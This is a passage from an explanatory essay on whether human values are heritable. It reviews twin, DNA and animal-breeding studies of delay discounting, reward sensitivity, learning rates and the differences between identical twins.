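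A more accurate heritability estimate would not settle this. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, accepts that twin estimates were almost certainly inflated but thinks the size of the coefficient is probably the least important part of the problem. Researchers do not know how genetic differences produce differences in behavior.

### Data that could separate the accounts

Researchers could rule out some explanations by applying several methods to the same value in the same population. Two more invented populations illustrate this. In the first, a reward weight multiplies a feature of the home that also averages zero, so a gene makes people more devout in some homes and less devout in others. In the second, additive genes explain 24 percent of the variance, and similar treatment adds 0.24 to the correlation between identical twins and 0.12 to the correlation between fraternal twins.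 The table shows the result each method would give with perfect data.

| How the value arises | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Identical twins reared apart | Additive DNA estimate | Sibling regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward weight | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Genes act on the value directly | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Two weights multiplied | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
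| Weight multiplied by home | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Additive genes and similar treatment | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Separated twins are the best test of whether genetic effects depend on the home, and sibling regression is the best test of whether similar treatment has inflated the twin estimates. No column distinguishes a reward weight from genes that act on the value directly. Better estimates of heritability could therefore settle the argument between Byrnes and Gusev without helping to decide between the innate-reward account and the genetic-content account.

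To distinguish those two, researchers would have to measure the reward weight. Among people who enjoy singing equally, the relevant variants should still predict devotion if genes act on it directly, but not if genes affect it only through enjoyment of singing. The measure would have to be reliable, because with a test whose scores are half noise, half of the association between the variants and devotion would remain even if enjoyment of singing were the only route. The same problem affects laboratory measures of learning dispositions, such as the discounting of delayed rewards, for which researchers already have DNA data.

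## Twin and DNA studies of discounting, reward sensitivity and learning

On the innate-reward account, people's values differ partly because their genes give them different reward functions and learning dispositions. If so, measures of these functions and dispositions should be heritable too, which researchers can check without measuring anyone's values. If identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins on one of these traits, that trait could not help explain why values are heritable. A positive result would be much less informative, because almost every human trait is heritable. Heritable differences in patience or in the enjoyment of reward would also be unsurprising if genes specified values directly, or if people mostly took their values from others.

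Most of the evidence concerns delay discounting, because a short questionnaire can measure it in thousands of people. Measuring reward sensitivity and learning rates requires longer tasks, and the twin studies of these traits are small.

### Delay discounting

Learners in the simplest models discount a delayed reward by a fixed percentage per step, but psychologists usually describe human choices with a different curve:

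V = A/(1 + kD)

Here *A* is the amount of the reward, *D* is the delay, *V* is what the reward is worth to the person now, and *k* is the person's discount rate. Suppose someone can have $55 today or $100 in 30 days. A person with a *k* of 0.01 per day values the later payment at 100/(1 + 0.3), or about $77, and waits. A person with a *k* of 0.05 values it at 100/(1 + 1.5), or $40, and takes the $55.

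Someone who discounts along this curve can also change their mind. If both payments are 60 days further off, the impatient person values the $55 at 55/4, or $13.75, and the $100 at 100/5.5, or about $18. They now intend to wait for the $100, but when the 60 days have passed they will take the $55. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage per day would never switch.

Twin estimates of the heritability of discounting vary with age. Rabinowitz, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults*, cite figures of 30 percent at age 12, 51 percent at age 14, and 35 to 66 percent in late adolescence. The increase from 12 to 14 resembles the rise in the heritability of political attitudes, though better measurement alone could produce it. Suppose the true heritability is 60 percent at both ages, but noise makes up half of the variation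 in scores at 12 and only 15 percent at 14. The measured heritability would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent at 12 and 0.6 × 0.85 = 51 percent at 14.

Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025) ran the largest DNA study of discounting, *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*. They gave 134,935 23andMe customers a 27-item questionnaire about hypothetical sums of money, then tested about 14 million DNA variants one at a time for an association with discounting. In 11 regions of the genome, or loci, a variant's association was too strong to put down to chance. Each of these variants has only a small effect. SNP heritability was about 10 percent, well below the twin estimates. The same gap appears for personality.

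An earlier study of 23,217 people by the same group found one variant significantly associated with discounting, near a gene called *GPM6B*. The new sample included those participants, but the association no longer reached even the ordinary 5 percent threshold for significance. Thorpe and colleagues suspect that the first result was a false positive, although mice without the gene behave differently on tests related to impulsivity.

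Results for children are less precise. *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children* (Deng, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a large American project that follows children as they grow up. At about age 11, the children made 42 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum immediately and $100 after a delay of six hours to five years. The computer lowered the immediate sum each time a child took it and raised it each time the child chose to wait, closing in on the amount at which the child had no preference.

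In 5,548 of these children, SNP heritability was 20 percent with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or close to 40 percent. No single variant reached significance. A polygenic score based on the adult results explained less than half of 1 percent of the variation in the children's discounting. If discounting is set from the start, much the same variants should affect it at 11 and at 40. Deng and colleagues could not test this well because their estimate of the genetic overlap between children and adults was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

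### Patience and schooling

Thorpe and colleagues also estimated the genetic correlation between discounting and other traits. This is 1 if the variants that raise one trait raise the other in strict proportion, −1 if they lower it in strict proportion, and 0 if the two sets of effects are unrelated. Steep discounting had a genetic correlation of −0.57 with length of education, −0.43 with household income, and −0.39 with intelligence. Squaring the correlation with education gives 0.32, so about a third of the influence that common variants have on discounting overlaps with their influence on education.

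The overlap has several possible explanations. Patient people may stay in school longer because the rewards of education come late. School may teach patience, or at least the arithmetic that makes an extra $45 for a month's wait look like a good deal. Some variants may also affect intelligence, which could affect both schooling and answers to questions about money.

Thorpe and colleagues tried to remove this overlap by subtracting the genetic influences on education, intelligence and executive function, which includes the ability to plan and to hold back impulses. Of 70 genetic correlations between discounting and other traits, 19 remained, including those with smoking and with a failure to plan ahead. Discounting is therefore not just a reflection of low cognitive ability. But the subtraction cannshow whether patience leads to more education or the reverse. If patience keeps people in school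 longer, removing the genetic influences on education also removes some of the genetic influences on patience.

Children provide some evidence about the direction of causation, because their final level of education cannot yet have affected how they discount. Rabinowitz and colleagues studied 4,972 children of mostly European ancestry from the same American project. After adjusting for household income, they found that children with a higher polygenic score for education discounted less steeply at age 10 or 11. However, these children had already spent several years in school, and those with higher scores may have understood the task better. Parents who share the same variants may also have taught their children to save.

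*Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) suggests an even larger overlap. Among men and women who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957, a polygenic score for discounting explained about 4.5 percent of the variation in years of education, almost as much as a score for education itself. It also explained 79 percent of the variation in the education score. Fieder and Huber warn against reading the 79 percent as a measure of genetic overlap, because shared samples and population structure can inflate it. They also used multi-trait scores where available, which draw on studies of related traits, so their discounting score may partly be an education score. The Wisconsin study never measured discounting, so they could not check how well the score predicts it.

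Discounting also changes with experience. Thorpe and colleagues cite evidence that drug use makes it steeper, and they expect poverty to affect it too. Distrust can also make a patient person look impatient. Someone who is willing to wait, but expects people to keep only half of such promises, should value $100 promised next month at $50 and take $55 today instead. A child who grows up among unreliable adults learns this expectation, and it may well be correct.

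Discounting on these questionnaires therefore seems to be partly learned. It may also differ from the discounting that matters for learning. In reinforcement learning, the discount rate determines how much a later reward strengthens an earlier action, whereas a choice about money next month is a deliberate decision by someone who already knows about banks, debts and promises. The same brain setting might affect both, but a questionnaire would then measure it only indirectly. Values could also influence the answers. The woman who goes to Mass every Sunday may choose the later $100 because her church taught her to put off pleasure.

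### Sensitivity to reward

Bogdan and Pizzagalli (2008), in *The heritability of hedonic capacity and perceived stress*, measured how strongly people respond to small rewards. They tested 20 identical and 15 fraternal twin pairs in a booth at a twins' festival in Ohio. On each trial, a mouth appeared briefly on a screen, and the participant had to say whether it was long (11 millimeters) or short (10 millimeters), which was hard to see. Correct answers sometimes earned five cents, three times as often for one mouth as for the other. Most people began to favor the answer that paid more often, without necessarily noticing.

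Bogdan and Pizzagalli measured this bias with a formula that compares correct and incorrect answers for the "rich" mouth, which paid more often, and the "lean" one:

log *b* = ½ log[(rich correct × lean incorrect)/(rich incorrect × lean correct)]

Suppose a participant sees each mouth 40 times and correctly identifies the rich one 32 times and the lean one 26 times. The fraction is (32 × 14)/(8 × 26), or about 2.15, and half of its base-10 logarithm is 0.17, close to the average bias of 0.16 in the final block of trials. A person with no preference would score zero.

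In that final block, the bias correlated at 0.59 between identical twins and −0.05 between fraternal twins. The standard formula gives a heritability of 2(0.59 + 0.05) = 128 percent, which is impossible. Bogdan and Pizzagalli's statistical model gave 46 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 72 percent. Interactions between genes could explain why the identical twins were so much more alike than the fraternal twins, but with only 15 fraternal pairs, chance is an equally good explanation.

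Another result from the same experiment is less favorable to the innate-reward account. Identical twins correlated at just 0.05 on the increase in bias from the first block to the last, a measure of how much the rewards changed a person's behavior during the session. Bogdan and Pizzagalli preferred the final block because participants had learned by then which answer paid more, and a difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either one. Still, the increase is the measure that most directly reflects learning from reward.

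Brain scans avoid some of the noise in behavioral measures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Inheritance of neural substrates for motivation and pleasure experience*, scanned 43 identical and 44 fraternal twin pairs while they waited for a chance to win money, a chance to avoid losing it, or neither. They measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that becomes active when people expect a reward. Its activity before possible gains had a heritability of 43 percent (confidence interval 19 to 62 percent). They found no significant heritability for its activity before possible losses.

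The published version, *Inheritance of Neural Substrates for Motivation and Pleasure*, reports heritabilities of 0.20 to 0.49 for brain activity before gains in individual voxels, the tiny blocks into which a scanner divides the brain. The range covers only voxels in clusters that had already shown significant heritability, and such selection tends to make estimates too high.

The twins also completed questionnaires about how much they enjoyed things. Those with more brain activity while waiting to win money reported somewhat more pleasure, and in the researchers' model, genes that influence both traits accounted for almost all of that association. But the correlations were only about 0.2, so brain activity explained only about 4 or 5 percent of the variance in reported pleasure.

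Neither experiment measured a response to primary reward. People are not born wanting money, so their response to it depends on what they have learned to do with it. The brain activity in Li and colleagues' scans also came before any payment, when participants were relying on a learned prediction. These heritable differences could come from the reward function, from learning, or from circumstances such as how badly someone needed the money.

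Researchers often cannot separate reward sensitivity from learning rate using behavior alone. In a simple model, a learner that expects nothing and then receives a reward raises its expectation by the learning rate multiplied by how large the reward feels. The expectation rises to 2 whether the learning rate is 0.2 and the felt reward is 10, or the learning rate is 0.4 and the felt reward is 5. Later trials can in principle distinguish these two learners, but doing so reliably takes many trials.

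### Learning about risks

*Quantifying the heritability of belief formation* (Vellani, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) tested 184 identical and 80 fraternal twin pairs, mostly in middle age. Participants estimated how likely they were to experience each of 40 unpleasant events, such as burglary or card fraud. After each estimate, they saw how often the event happens to people like them. Later they estimated all the risks again.

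Suppose someone puts their risk of burglary at 20 percent, learns that the average is 40 percent, and later says 32 percent. Their first estimate was off by 20 points, and they moved 12 points toward the average. Vellani and colleagues called the average movement "update". They also calculated a learning score for each person, the correlation across events between the sizes of the error and the movement. A high score means that a person revised their estimates more when their errors were larger.

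The heritability of the learning score was 15 percent, with a confidence interval from 1 to 29 percent. The heritability of update was 13 percent, with a confidence interval that reached zero. Other measures from the same task were more heritable. Genes accounted for 27 percent of the variation in first estimates, 35 percent in ratings of how bad the events would be, and 39 percent in memory for the true figures.

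The study can't establish that genes have more effect on how bad things seem to people than on how people learn, a difference that would suggest the reward function matters more than learning dispositions. The confidence intervals overlap, and the study had only about a 15 percent chance of detecting a genetic effect on learning. The learning score is also likely to be noisier than an average of simple ratings. If its reliability were 0.4, meaning that 40 percent of its variation reflected lasting differences between people, its estimated heritability of 0.15 would imply that those differences were about 38 percent heritable (0.15/0.4).

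Another problem is that a belief can be heritable because the fact it describes is heritable. Identical twins may both expect a certain disease because they share a genetic risk of it and have seen it in their family. For people's first estimates of risk, Vellani and colleagues found a heritability of 33 percent for conditions with a known genetic component and 19 percent for other events, but they did not consider this a real difference. The 19 percent figure suggests that perceptions of risk are somewhat heritable even when the risk itself has no known genetic component.

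### Learning what counts as fair

The study closest to the question of how people learn values is *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* (Jin, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 48 identical and 45 fraternal twin pairs in Beijing, aged 16 to 26, on the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, giving up money rather than accept unfair treatment.

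Each twin responded to 48 offers that gave them between 4 and 50 percent of the total. They believed that half of the offers came from other people and half from a computer, but the researchers had set all of them in advance. As the game went on, the twins became more willing to accept offers of a given size from people, but not from the computer. They seemed to be adjusting what they expected from other people.

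Jin and colleagues described this with a model in which each person has a norm, the share they regard as fair. A person who receives an amount *r* values accepting the offer at

(1 − β)*r* + β*r*(share − norm)

and values rejecting it at zero. The parameter β is sensitivity to fairness. At β = 0 the person cares only about the money, and at higher values an offer below the norm counts more heavily against accepting. After each offer from a person, the norm moves toward the share just offered:

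new norm = old norm + α(share − old norm)

The parameter α is the learning rate. The update is the same kind that a reinforcement learner makes after an unexpected reward, except that it changes the learner's standard of fairness.

Suppose two people each have a β of 0.9 and a starting norm of 40 percent, and each receives a series of offers of 10 yuan out of 50, a share of 20 percent. At first, accepting is worth 1 + 9(0.20 − 0.40) = −0.8, so both lean toward rejecting. If α is 0.3, the norm falls to 34 percent after one offer and about 30 percent after two, and accepting is then worth slightly more than zero. If α is 0.1, the norm takes six offers to fall that far. The person with the higher learning rate therefore comes to see a fifth of the money as acceptable sooner.

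Jin and colleagues fitted the model to each twin's choices and compared the fitted parameters within pairs. Heritability was 41 percent for the starting norm, 36 percent for the learning rate and 32 percent for sensitivity to fairness. All three estimates have wide confidence intervals, and the interval for the learning rate ran from 13 to 55 percent. That result came from a twin model without the shared environment. When the researchers included it, the learning rate estimate fell to 25 percent and the interval reached zero. The starting norm and sensitivity to fairness were also so closely correlated, at 0.87, that their heritability estimates hardly count as separate findings.

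If the heritability of the learning rate is real, it supports the cultural-learning account at least as much as the innate-reward account. The participants changed their standard of fairness to match what other people seemed to do. Genes that make someone quick to adopt the norms around them could make values heritable even if every value came from other people. The starting norm does not distinguish between the accounts either, because the twins had had at least 16 years to learn what is fair. A shift in expectations during one session in a scanner may also have little to do with a lifelong belief in equality.

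### Would the same person get the same score again?

A twin study of learning rates assumes that each person's rate is stable. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, checked this with two tasks, each given twice, five weeks apart. In one, 69 people learned which of two pictures was more likely to win or lose them money. In the other, 47 people chose between two shapes, and the better choice changed from time to time. The researchers estimated separate learning rates for gains and losses, using several versions of a reinforcement learning model and several ways of fitting it.

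Learning rates for gains correlated at no more than 0.24 between the two sessions in either task. For losses, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, depending on the task and the method. Scores on a short personality questionnaire correlated at 0.68 to 0.93 over the same five weeks.

Imprecise fitting explains only part of this. Schaaf and colleagues also simulated learners with fixed settings doing both tasks twice. With the better fitting methods, the learners' estimated learning rates correlated at 0.53 to 0.87 between the two runs, so the tasks could have detected stable learning rates in the human participants if there were any. Perhaps people learn differently depending on their mood, their strategy or what they remember from last time. A sensible learner should also adjust its learning rate to the situation, giving new information more weight when the world is changing quickly.

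Low reliability limits the heritability that twin studies can find. Identical twins should rarely resemble each other on a stable trait more than a person resembles themselves five weeks later, so a learning rate with a retest correlation of 0.2 could hardly show a heritability much above 20 percent. Jin and colleagues' estimate of 36 percent would need a more reliable task than most of those Schaaf and colleagues used. They cite one such task, in which participants stated their predictions outright, so that researchers could calculate learning rates directly. Its retest correlations were 0.74 to 0.82. Jin and colleagues found that faster learners had fewer depressive symptoms eight years later, which suggests that their measure captured something lasting, but only 122 of the 186 twins took part in the follow-up and the association was fairly weak.

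Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the retest reliability of discounting as high in adolescents and adults, which is one reason to trust heritability estimates for discounting more than those for learning rates.

A genetic difference in behavior may not show up in the parameters of a model fitted to that behavior. In *Motivational learning biases are differentially modulated by genetic determinants*, Richter, de Boer and colleagues (2021) had 281 people learn when to press a button and when to hold back, either to win money or to avoid losing it. Carriers of one variant, which is associated with fewer dopamine D2 receptors in part of the brain, were worse at learning to hold back in order to win. The researchers had seen this in two earlier groups and saw it again in a third. Yet none of the six parameters in their model, including learning rate and sensitivity to reward and punishment, differed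 between carriers and non-carriers, which they count as a limitation of the model.

Their result leaves open whether learning rates are heritable, because a trait can be highly heritable without depending much on any one variant. But it conflicts with a result from the Beijing study, in which Jin and colleagues reported that carriers of the same variant had lower learning rates for fairness norms, though the difference fell just short of significance. The two studies used different tasks, so both results could be correct. Still, the discounting research gives reason to doubt small studies of single variants, since a finding from 23,217 people disappeared when the sample grew.

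### From settings to values

Even perfect measures of these settings would not show whether they affect values. Thorpe and colleagues compared discounting with 109 other traits, but the categories they report cover health, psychiatric disorders, drug use, cognition, brain measures and social circumstances, not moral or political values. The twin studies of reward sensitivity looked for links with pleasure, stress and depression. Jin and colleagues measured something like a value, the starting norm of fairness, but its correlation with the learning rate was weak (−0.18). This is not strong evidence against a link, because a fast learner's norms should depend on how other people behave and could end up either strict or lenient.

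Any one setting probably also has only a small effect on a value. Suppose patience is 50 percent heritable and patient people are somewhat more devout, with a correlation of 0.2. Even if patience causes all of that association, it explains 0.2² = 4 percent of the variation in devotion, and genetic differences in patience explain half of that, or 2 percent. If devotion is 40 percent heritable, patience accounts for a twentieth of its heritability, and it would take twenty independent settings of this size to account for all of it. This is compatible with the innate-reward account, since a brain may have many such settings, but researchers would have to measure many of them to test the account.

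The American children who chose between sums of money at age 11 could provide a first test. Researchers have their DNA and measured their discounting before most of them had political opinions. Surveying them about religion and politics as adults would show whether early discounting, and the genetic variants associated with it, predict those values. Researchers would need to measure discounting several times to know whether the variants predict values only through it. They would also have to account for schooling, which could affect both patience and politics.

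## Why identical twins differ in their values

Suppose the woman who goes to Mass every Sunday grew up with an identical twin. The girls had the same parents, the same parish and practically the same DNA, but the sister stopped going to church at nineteen and doesn't miss it. Identical twins often disagree. In *Not by Twins Alone*, Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues analyzed a large American survey of opinions on 28 topics, such as the death penalty and school prayer. The correlations between identical twins ranged from 0.28, for men's views on federal housing, to 0.70, for women's views on couples living together. Longer questionnaires give higher correlations, but still well below 1.

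On the innate-reward account, the two sisters started life with nearly the same reward function. Their disagreement would show that one reward function can lead to different values, but only if their questionnaire answers reflect a real difference in values and their brains were alike to begin with.

### Measurement error and passing moods

The non-shared environment includes measurement error, even a box ticked by mistake. Mistakes of this kind add to the variation in scores but not to the resemblance between twins. If researchers know a questionnaire's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that isn't error, they can correct for this:

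true correlation = observed correlation / reliability

With an observed correlation of 0.45 between identical twins' scores and a reliability of 0.75, the true correlation is 0.60. The twins share 45 percent of the variance in scores. Of the other 55 percent, 25 points are measurement error and 30 are real differences between the twins. Error therefore accounts for a little under half of the apparent difference, and the real differences make up 40 percent of the true variance (30 of 75 points).

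The result depends on how researchers measure reliability. One method checks whether a person's answers to different questions on the same form agree. This doesn't correct for passing moods, because someone who has just quarreled with her priest may give less religious answers to every question. Repeating the questions a few weeks later does. Hatemi and colleagues repeated theirs after about two years, with nearly 4,000 twins aged 50 or over. After that long, a person who has changed her mind about the death penalty looks the same as one who answered carelessly, so correcting for unreliability may remove some real differences.

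Identical twins seem to differ fairly little in religiousness once measurement error is removed. Koenig, McGue and Iacono (2008), in *Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood*, gave female twins in Minnesota nine questions about prayer, churchgoing, reading scripture and similar matters. They surveyed one group at 14 and 18 and another at 20 and 25. Identical twins' scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 at every age. The reliability of the scores, estimated from how well the nine answers agreed, was 0.84 to 0.88. Correcting for this raises the correlations to between 0.85 and 0.89, so differences between identical twins account for only 11 to 15 percent of the true variance.

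Identical twins differ more in authoritarianism. *Authoritarianism as a personality trait* (Ludeke and Krueger, 2013) reports two surveys of middle-aged twins, taken 15 years apart. Identical twins' scores correlated at 0.67 and 0.59, or about 0.71 and 0.68 after the same correction, so differences between them account for roughly 30 percent of the true variance. In the earlier German study that Kandler and colleagues cite, the corrected correlation was 0.88, which puts that share at only 12 percent.

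### Do the differences last?

Researchers can check whether a difference between identical twins lasts by testing whether one twin's score at 20 predicts her own score at 25 better than it predicts her sister's. If the twins differed at 20 only because of measurement error or mood, it should predict both equally well, so a better prediction of her own score means that some of the difference has lasted. Subtracting the correlation with her sister's later score from the correlation with her own gives the share of total variance that comes from these lasting differences.

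| Trait and interval | Correlation with own later score | Correlation with identical twin's later score | Lasting difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiousness, age 14 to 18 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Religiousness, age 20 to 25 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Authoritarianism, over 15 years | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

A woman's religiousness at 20 thus predicted her own at 25 only slightly better than it predicted her twin's. Koenig and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.3 between the non-shared influences at the two ages, and concluded that different events matter at different ages. Ludeke and Krueger estimated the corresponding correlation for authoritarianism at 0.36.

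These correlations understate how stable the differences are, because the non-shared part includes measurement error, which does not carry over from one survey to the next. At 20 and 25, the non-shared part made up 24 percent of the variance in religiousness. About half of that was error, and about half of the rest, 6 percent of the variance, lasted. For authoritarianism, real differences between identical twins made up about 27 percent of the variance, and 11 percent lasted for 15 years. The 11 percent may be an underestimate, since Ludeke and Krueger used different questions the second time.

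So perhaps half of the real difference between identical twins fades over these periods. New differences must replace the old ones, because the twins were no less alike in religiousness at 25 than at 14. This fits poorly with the idea that people keep drifting toward whatever suits their innate reward function, which should make identical twins more alike over time. A weaker version fits better, in which new experiences keep creating differences that the twins' similar reward functions gradually reduce. But differences could fade for other reasons. For example, a woman who took up religion to please a boyfriend may drop it when he leaves, whatever her reward function.

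Favoritism toward one's own group shows a similar mix of stability and change. Lewis and Bates, in *Temporal Stability in Group Favoritism is Mostly Attributable to Genetic Factors*, surveyed twins about it twice over ten years. The two scores correlated at 0.67, and genes accounted for 74 percent of this stability. Changes came almost entirely from the non-shared environment.

The Danish study by Rasmussen and colleagues is an exception, because it traced changes in social views to the shared environment. According to Dolan, the social questions covered crime, homosexuality and national customs. It is not obvious why adult twins would change their minds together on these subjects, unless they still influence each other or share many friends.

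### The search for experiences that matter

If experience makes identical twins differ, researchers should be able to find some of the experiences responsible. In 2000, Turkheimer and Waldron reviewed 43 studies that had looked for them. The studies measured how siblings differed in their treatment by parents and teachers, their friends, their relationships with each other, and things like birth order. *Towards a Greater Understanding of the Role of the Environment* (Marzecki, Widanaralalage and colleagues, 2025) reports that the measured factors explained on average less than 2 percent of the variation in behavior.

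Later studies did no better. According to Plomin (2024), in *Nonshared environment*, such a study has to show that parents treat their children differently, that the difference in treatment goes with a difference in how the children turn out, and that this link remains after researchers account for genes. Many candidate causes fail the last test. If a mother is stricter with the more defiant of two ordinary siblings, her strictness may be a response to a genetic difference between them. Studies of identical twins largely avoid this problem because the twins have nearly the same DNA.

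The largest study Plomin describes followed 4,000 pairs of twins from preschool to adulthood. Parents' ratings of many features of the twins' surroundings, summed across childhood and adolescence, predicted just 0.2 percent of the non-shared variance in the behavior problems that the twins reported at 21. *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* takes the opposite view. Plomin replies that positive results usually come from studies in which one person, typically a parent, rates both the parenting and the child. The effects are modest even then, and they disappear when different people rate each.

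Nearly all of this research is about behavior problems and mental health, so it provides little evidence about faith or politics. Koenig and colleagues suggest that marriage, children, a serious illness or the death of a friend might change how religious someone is, but did not measure any of these. Differences in women's churchgoing might well depend more on their husbands' religion than differences in their anxiety depend on their mothers' strictness.

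Interviews can reveal experiences that questionnaires miss. Marzecki and colleagues found seven interview studies of identical twins who differed in some way, but none concerned religion, politics or moral values. The closest was a Swedish study of pairs in which only one twin played the piano or another keyboard instrument. The players were more interested in music, and some saw it as part of who they were. The researchers found no particular difference in upbringing that explained this across pairs. In a study of smoking, some twins had taken it up to fit in with a group of friends, while their siblings did not see themselves as the kind of person who smokes.

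Chance differences in friendship could be one reason identical twins differ. For *Do MZ twins have discordant experiences of friendship?*, Asbury, Moran and Plomin (2017) collected questionnaires from 497 families with identical twins, and 112 families described differences in the twins' relationships with other children. Some families attributed these differences to chance, while others thought that one twin was more vulnerable or that the twins already behaved differently. In the last two cases, an earlier difference between the twins may have led to their different friendships.

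Single dramatic events seem to matter less than biographies suggest. Plomin cites interviews with pairs of adult identical twins where only one twin in each pair had suffered from major depression. Just one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence.

Many small experiences could still add up to a large effect. If 100 independent kinds of experience each explained 0.3 percent of the variation in devotion, together they would explain 30 percent, but a study that measured three of them would explain less than 1 percent. Geneticists face a similar problem with DNA variants, but they can list the variants, while nobody can list everything that might happen to a person. The effect of one event may also depend on many others. The failure to find the important experiences is therefore good evidence that the things researchers measured don't have large, consistent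 effects, but only weak evidence that experience doesn't matter.

### Chance in development

Identical twins may also differ before they have had much experience. Their genomes differ slightly because cells make copying errors when they divide. Plomin puts the average difference at five mutations from early development, while Byrnes's *Heritability: Five Battles* cites a study that found about 360 new mutations between twins. Either number is tiny in a genome of three billion letters. Researchers have compared twins in pairs where only one has a psychiatric disorder, mostly using blood samples, and have had little success finding extra mutations in the affected twin.

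Identical twins differ much more in the chemical marks on their DNA that affect gene activity. For one such mark, methylation, the average correlation between twins is only 0.14 across hundreds of thousands of sites. But the marks vary between tissues, so a difference in blood may not reflect a difference in the brain. They can also change during life, so some of the differences between twins may be effects of experience.

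The way a brain grows may be a larger source of difference. Genes guide how nerve cells grow but do not fix where every fiber ends up. Plomin cites the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who predicted in 1987 that identical twins would have differences in wiring that affect how their brains work. More recently, Kevin Mitchell has written about the role of chance in brain development.

In 1993, Molenaar, Boomsma and Dolan, in *A third source of developmental differences*, argued that such processes deserve a place of their own beside genes and environment. They had in mind processes of growth that are nonlinear, so that a tiny difference at one stage can become a large one later. Molenaar and Raijmakers, in *Additional aspects of third source variation for the genetic analysis*, discuss twin simulations that use a simple equation of this kind:

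next *x* = *k* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Here *x* is the state of a developing feature, and *k* controls how it grows. Suppose identical twins have the same *k*, but one starts at 0.400 and the other at 0.401. If *k* is 2, both soon settle at 0.5. If *k* is 4, they are still close after three steps, at 0.52 and 0.51, but after ten steps one is at 0.30 and the other is almost at 1. With this larger *k*, the equation magnifies a difference too small to notice at the start, without any randomness. Real brains may not develop like this, but the example shows how twins could end up different without any important difference in their genes or surroundings.

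Molenaar and colleagues acknowledge that in human data, this third source, developmental chance, is mixed up with environmental influences within the family. A twin study produces a single figure for everything that makes identical twins differ. Suppose that figure is 0.30 after correction for error. Experience might contribute 0.25 and developmental chance 0.05, or the other way round, and the correlation between identical twins would be the same. Adding siblings or adoptees doesn't separate the two, because neither unique experiences nor developmental chance makes relatives more alike.

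Measuring twins' experiences would help only in part, because any differences left unexplained could come from chance in development or from unmeasured experiences. Chance and experience also become harder to separate as children grow up. A girl who is slightly more timid than her twin because of how her brain happened to form will make different friends, and those friends will influence her. Turkheimer describes development in general as nonlinear, interactive and hard to control in experiments.

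This uncertainty matters for the innate-reward account because chance could affect the circuits that supply reward as well as those that learn from it. The sister who left the church may have had the same reward function as her twin but met people at nineteen who introduced her to something she preferred. Or she may always have enjoyed singing with others a little less, because of chance differences in brain development before birth. Only the first explanation would show that one reward function can lead to different values. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need learners whose starting point and surroundings they can control, such as laboratory animals or artificial networks.

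## Animals bred for a drive, and animals with identical genes

Researchers can control the breeding and surroundings of animals in ways they cannot with people. They can choose parents for a behavior over many generations and then look for what has changed in the offspring. They can also raise animals with nearly identical genes in nearly identical surroundings and measure how much the animals still differ. These experiments concern drives and habits, such as running, exploring and approaching people, because mice and fish have nothing like a faith or a political conviction.

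### How heritable animal behavior is

Dochtermann, Schwab and colleagues (2019), in *The Heritability of Behavior*, combined 476 heritability estimates from 101 publications on non-human animals. The average was 0.235, with a 95 percent interval from 0.200 to 0.271. Migration and dispersal had the highest average, 0.456, though it came from only 15 estimates. Mating behavior averaged 0.347 and foraging 0.196. Heritability did not differ significantly between wild and domestic animals, or between the laboratory and the field.

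The average is lower than most twin estimates for human values, but the two are not directly comparable because the animal figures include only additive genetic effects, while twin estimates can also include non-additive ones. The heritability of behavior does not seem unusual among animal traits, since Dochtermann and colleagues note that earlier reviews found similar heritabilities for physiology. In wild birds and mammals, *Low interspecific variation and no phylogenetic signal in additive genetic variance* reports an average of 0.35 over 1,822 estimates, but more than two-thirds of these concern body size or shape and only 126 concern behavior.

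Even a modest heritability allows breeders to change a behavior a great deal. In the simplest model, offspring inherit only the additive part of their parents' advantage:

change per generation = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of the population)

If the chosen parents run 2,000 more wheel revolutions a day than average and heritability is 0.235, their offspring will run about 470 more than average. Repeating this selection for twenty generations can produce animals unlike any in the original population.

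### Mice bred to run

*Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* (Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented experiment of this kind, which began in 1993 with 224 genetically varied mice. After two generations of random mating, the researchers divided the mice into eight separate lines. In four lines, they give every young adult a running wheel for six days and choose as parents the male and female from each family that run most on the last two days. In the four control lines, they choose parents without regard to running.

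The replicate lines help separate the effects of selection from the chance changes that occur in small populations. If a trait drifted at random in all eight lines, the four selected lines would all end up higher than the four controls only once in 70 times. With only one line of each kind, the selected line would end up higher about half the time.

After about 22 generations, three of the selected lines had leveled off at 2.5 to 3 times as much running as the controls, and the fourth followed a few generations later. The experiment has now passed its hundredth generation. The selected mice run farther mainly by running faster, not longer. In one test, selected females averaged 12,361 wheel revolutions a day (about 14 kilometers), and control females averaged 4,400 (about 5 kilometers).

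A mouse might run more because it enjoys running more, but stronger legs or greater restlessness could have the same effect. *Physical activity and reward the role of dopamine* (2024) points out that selection for running need not have changed the brain's reward circuits.

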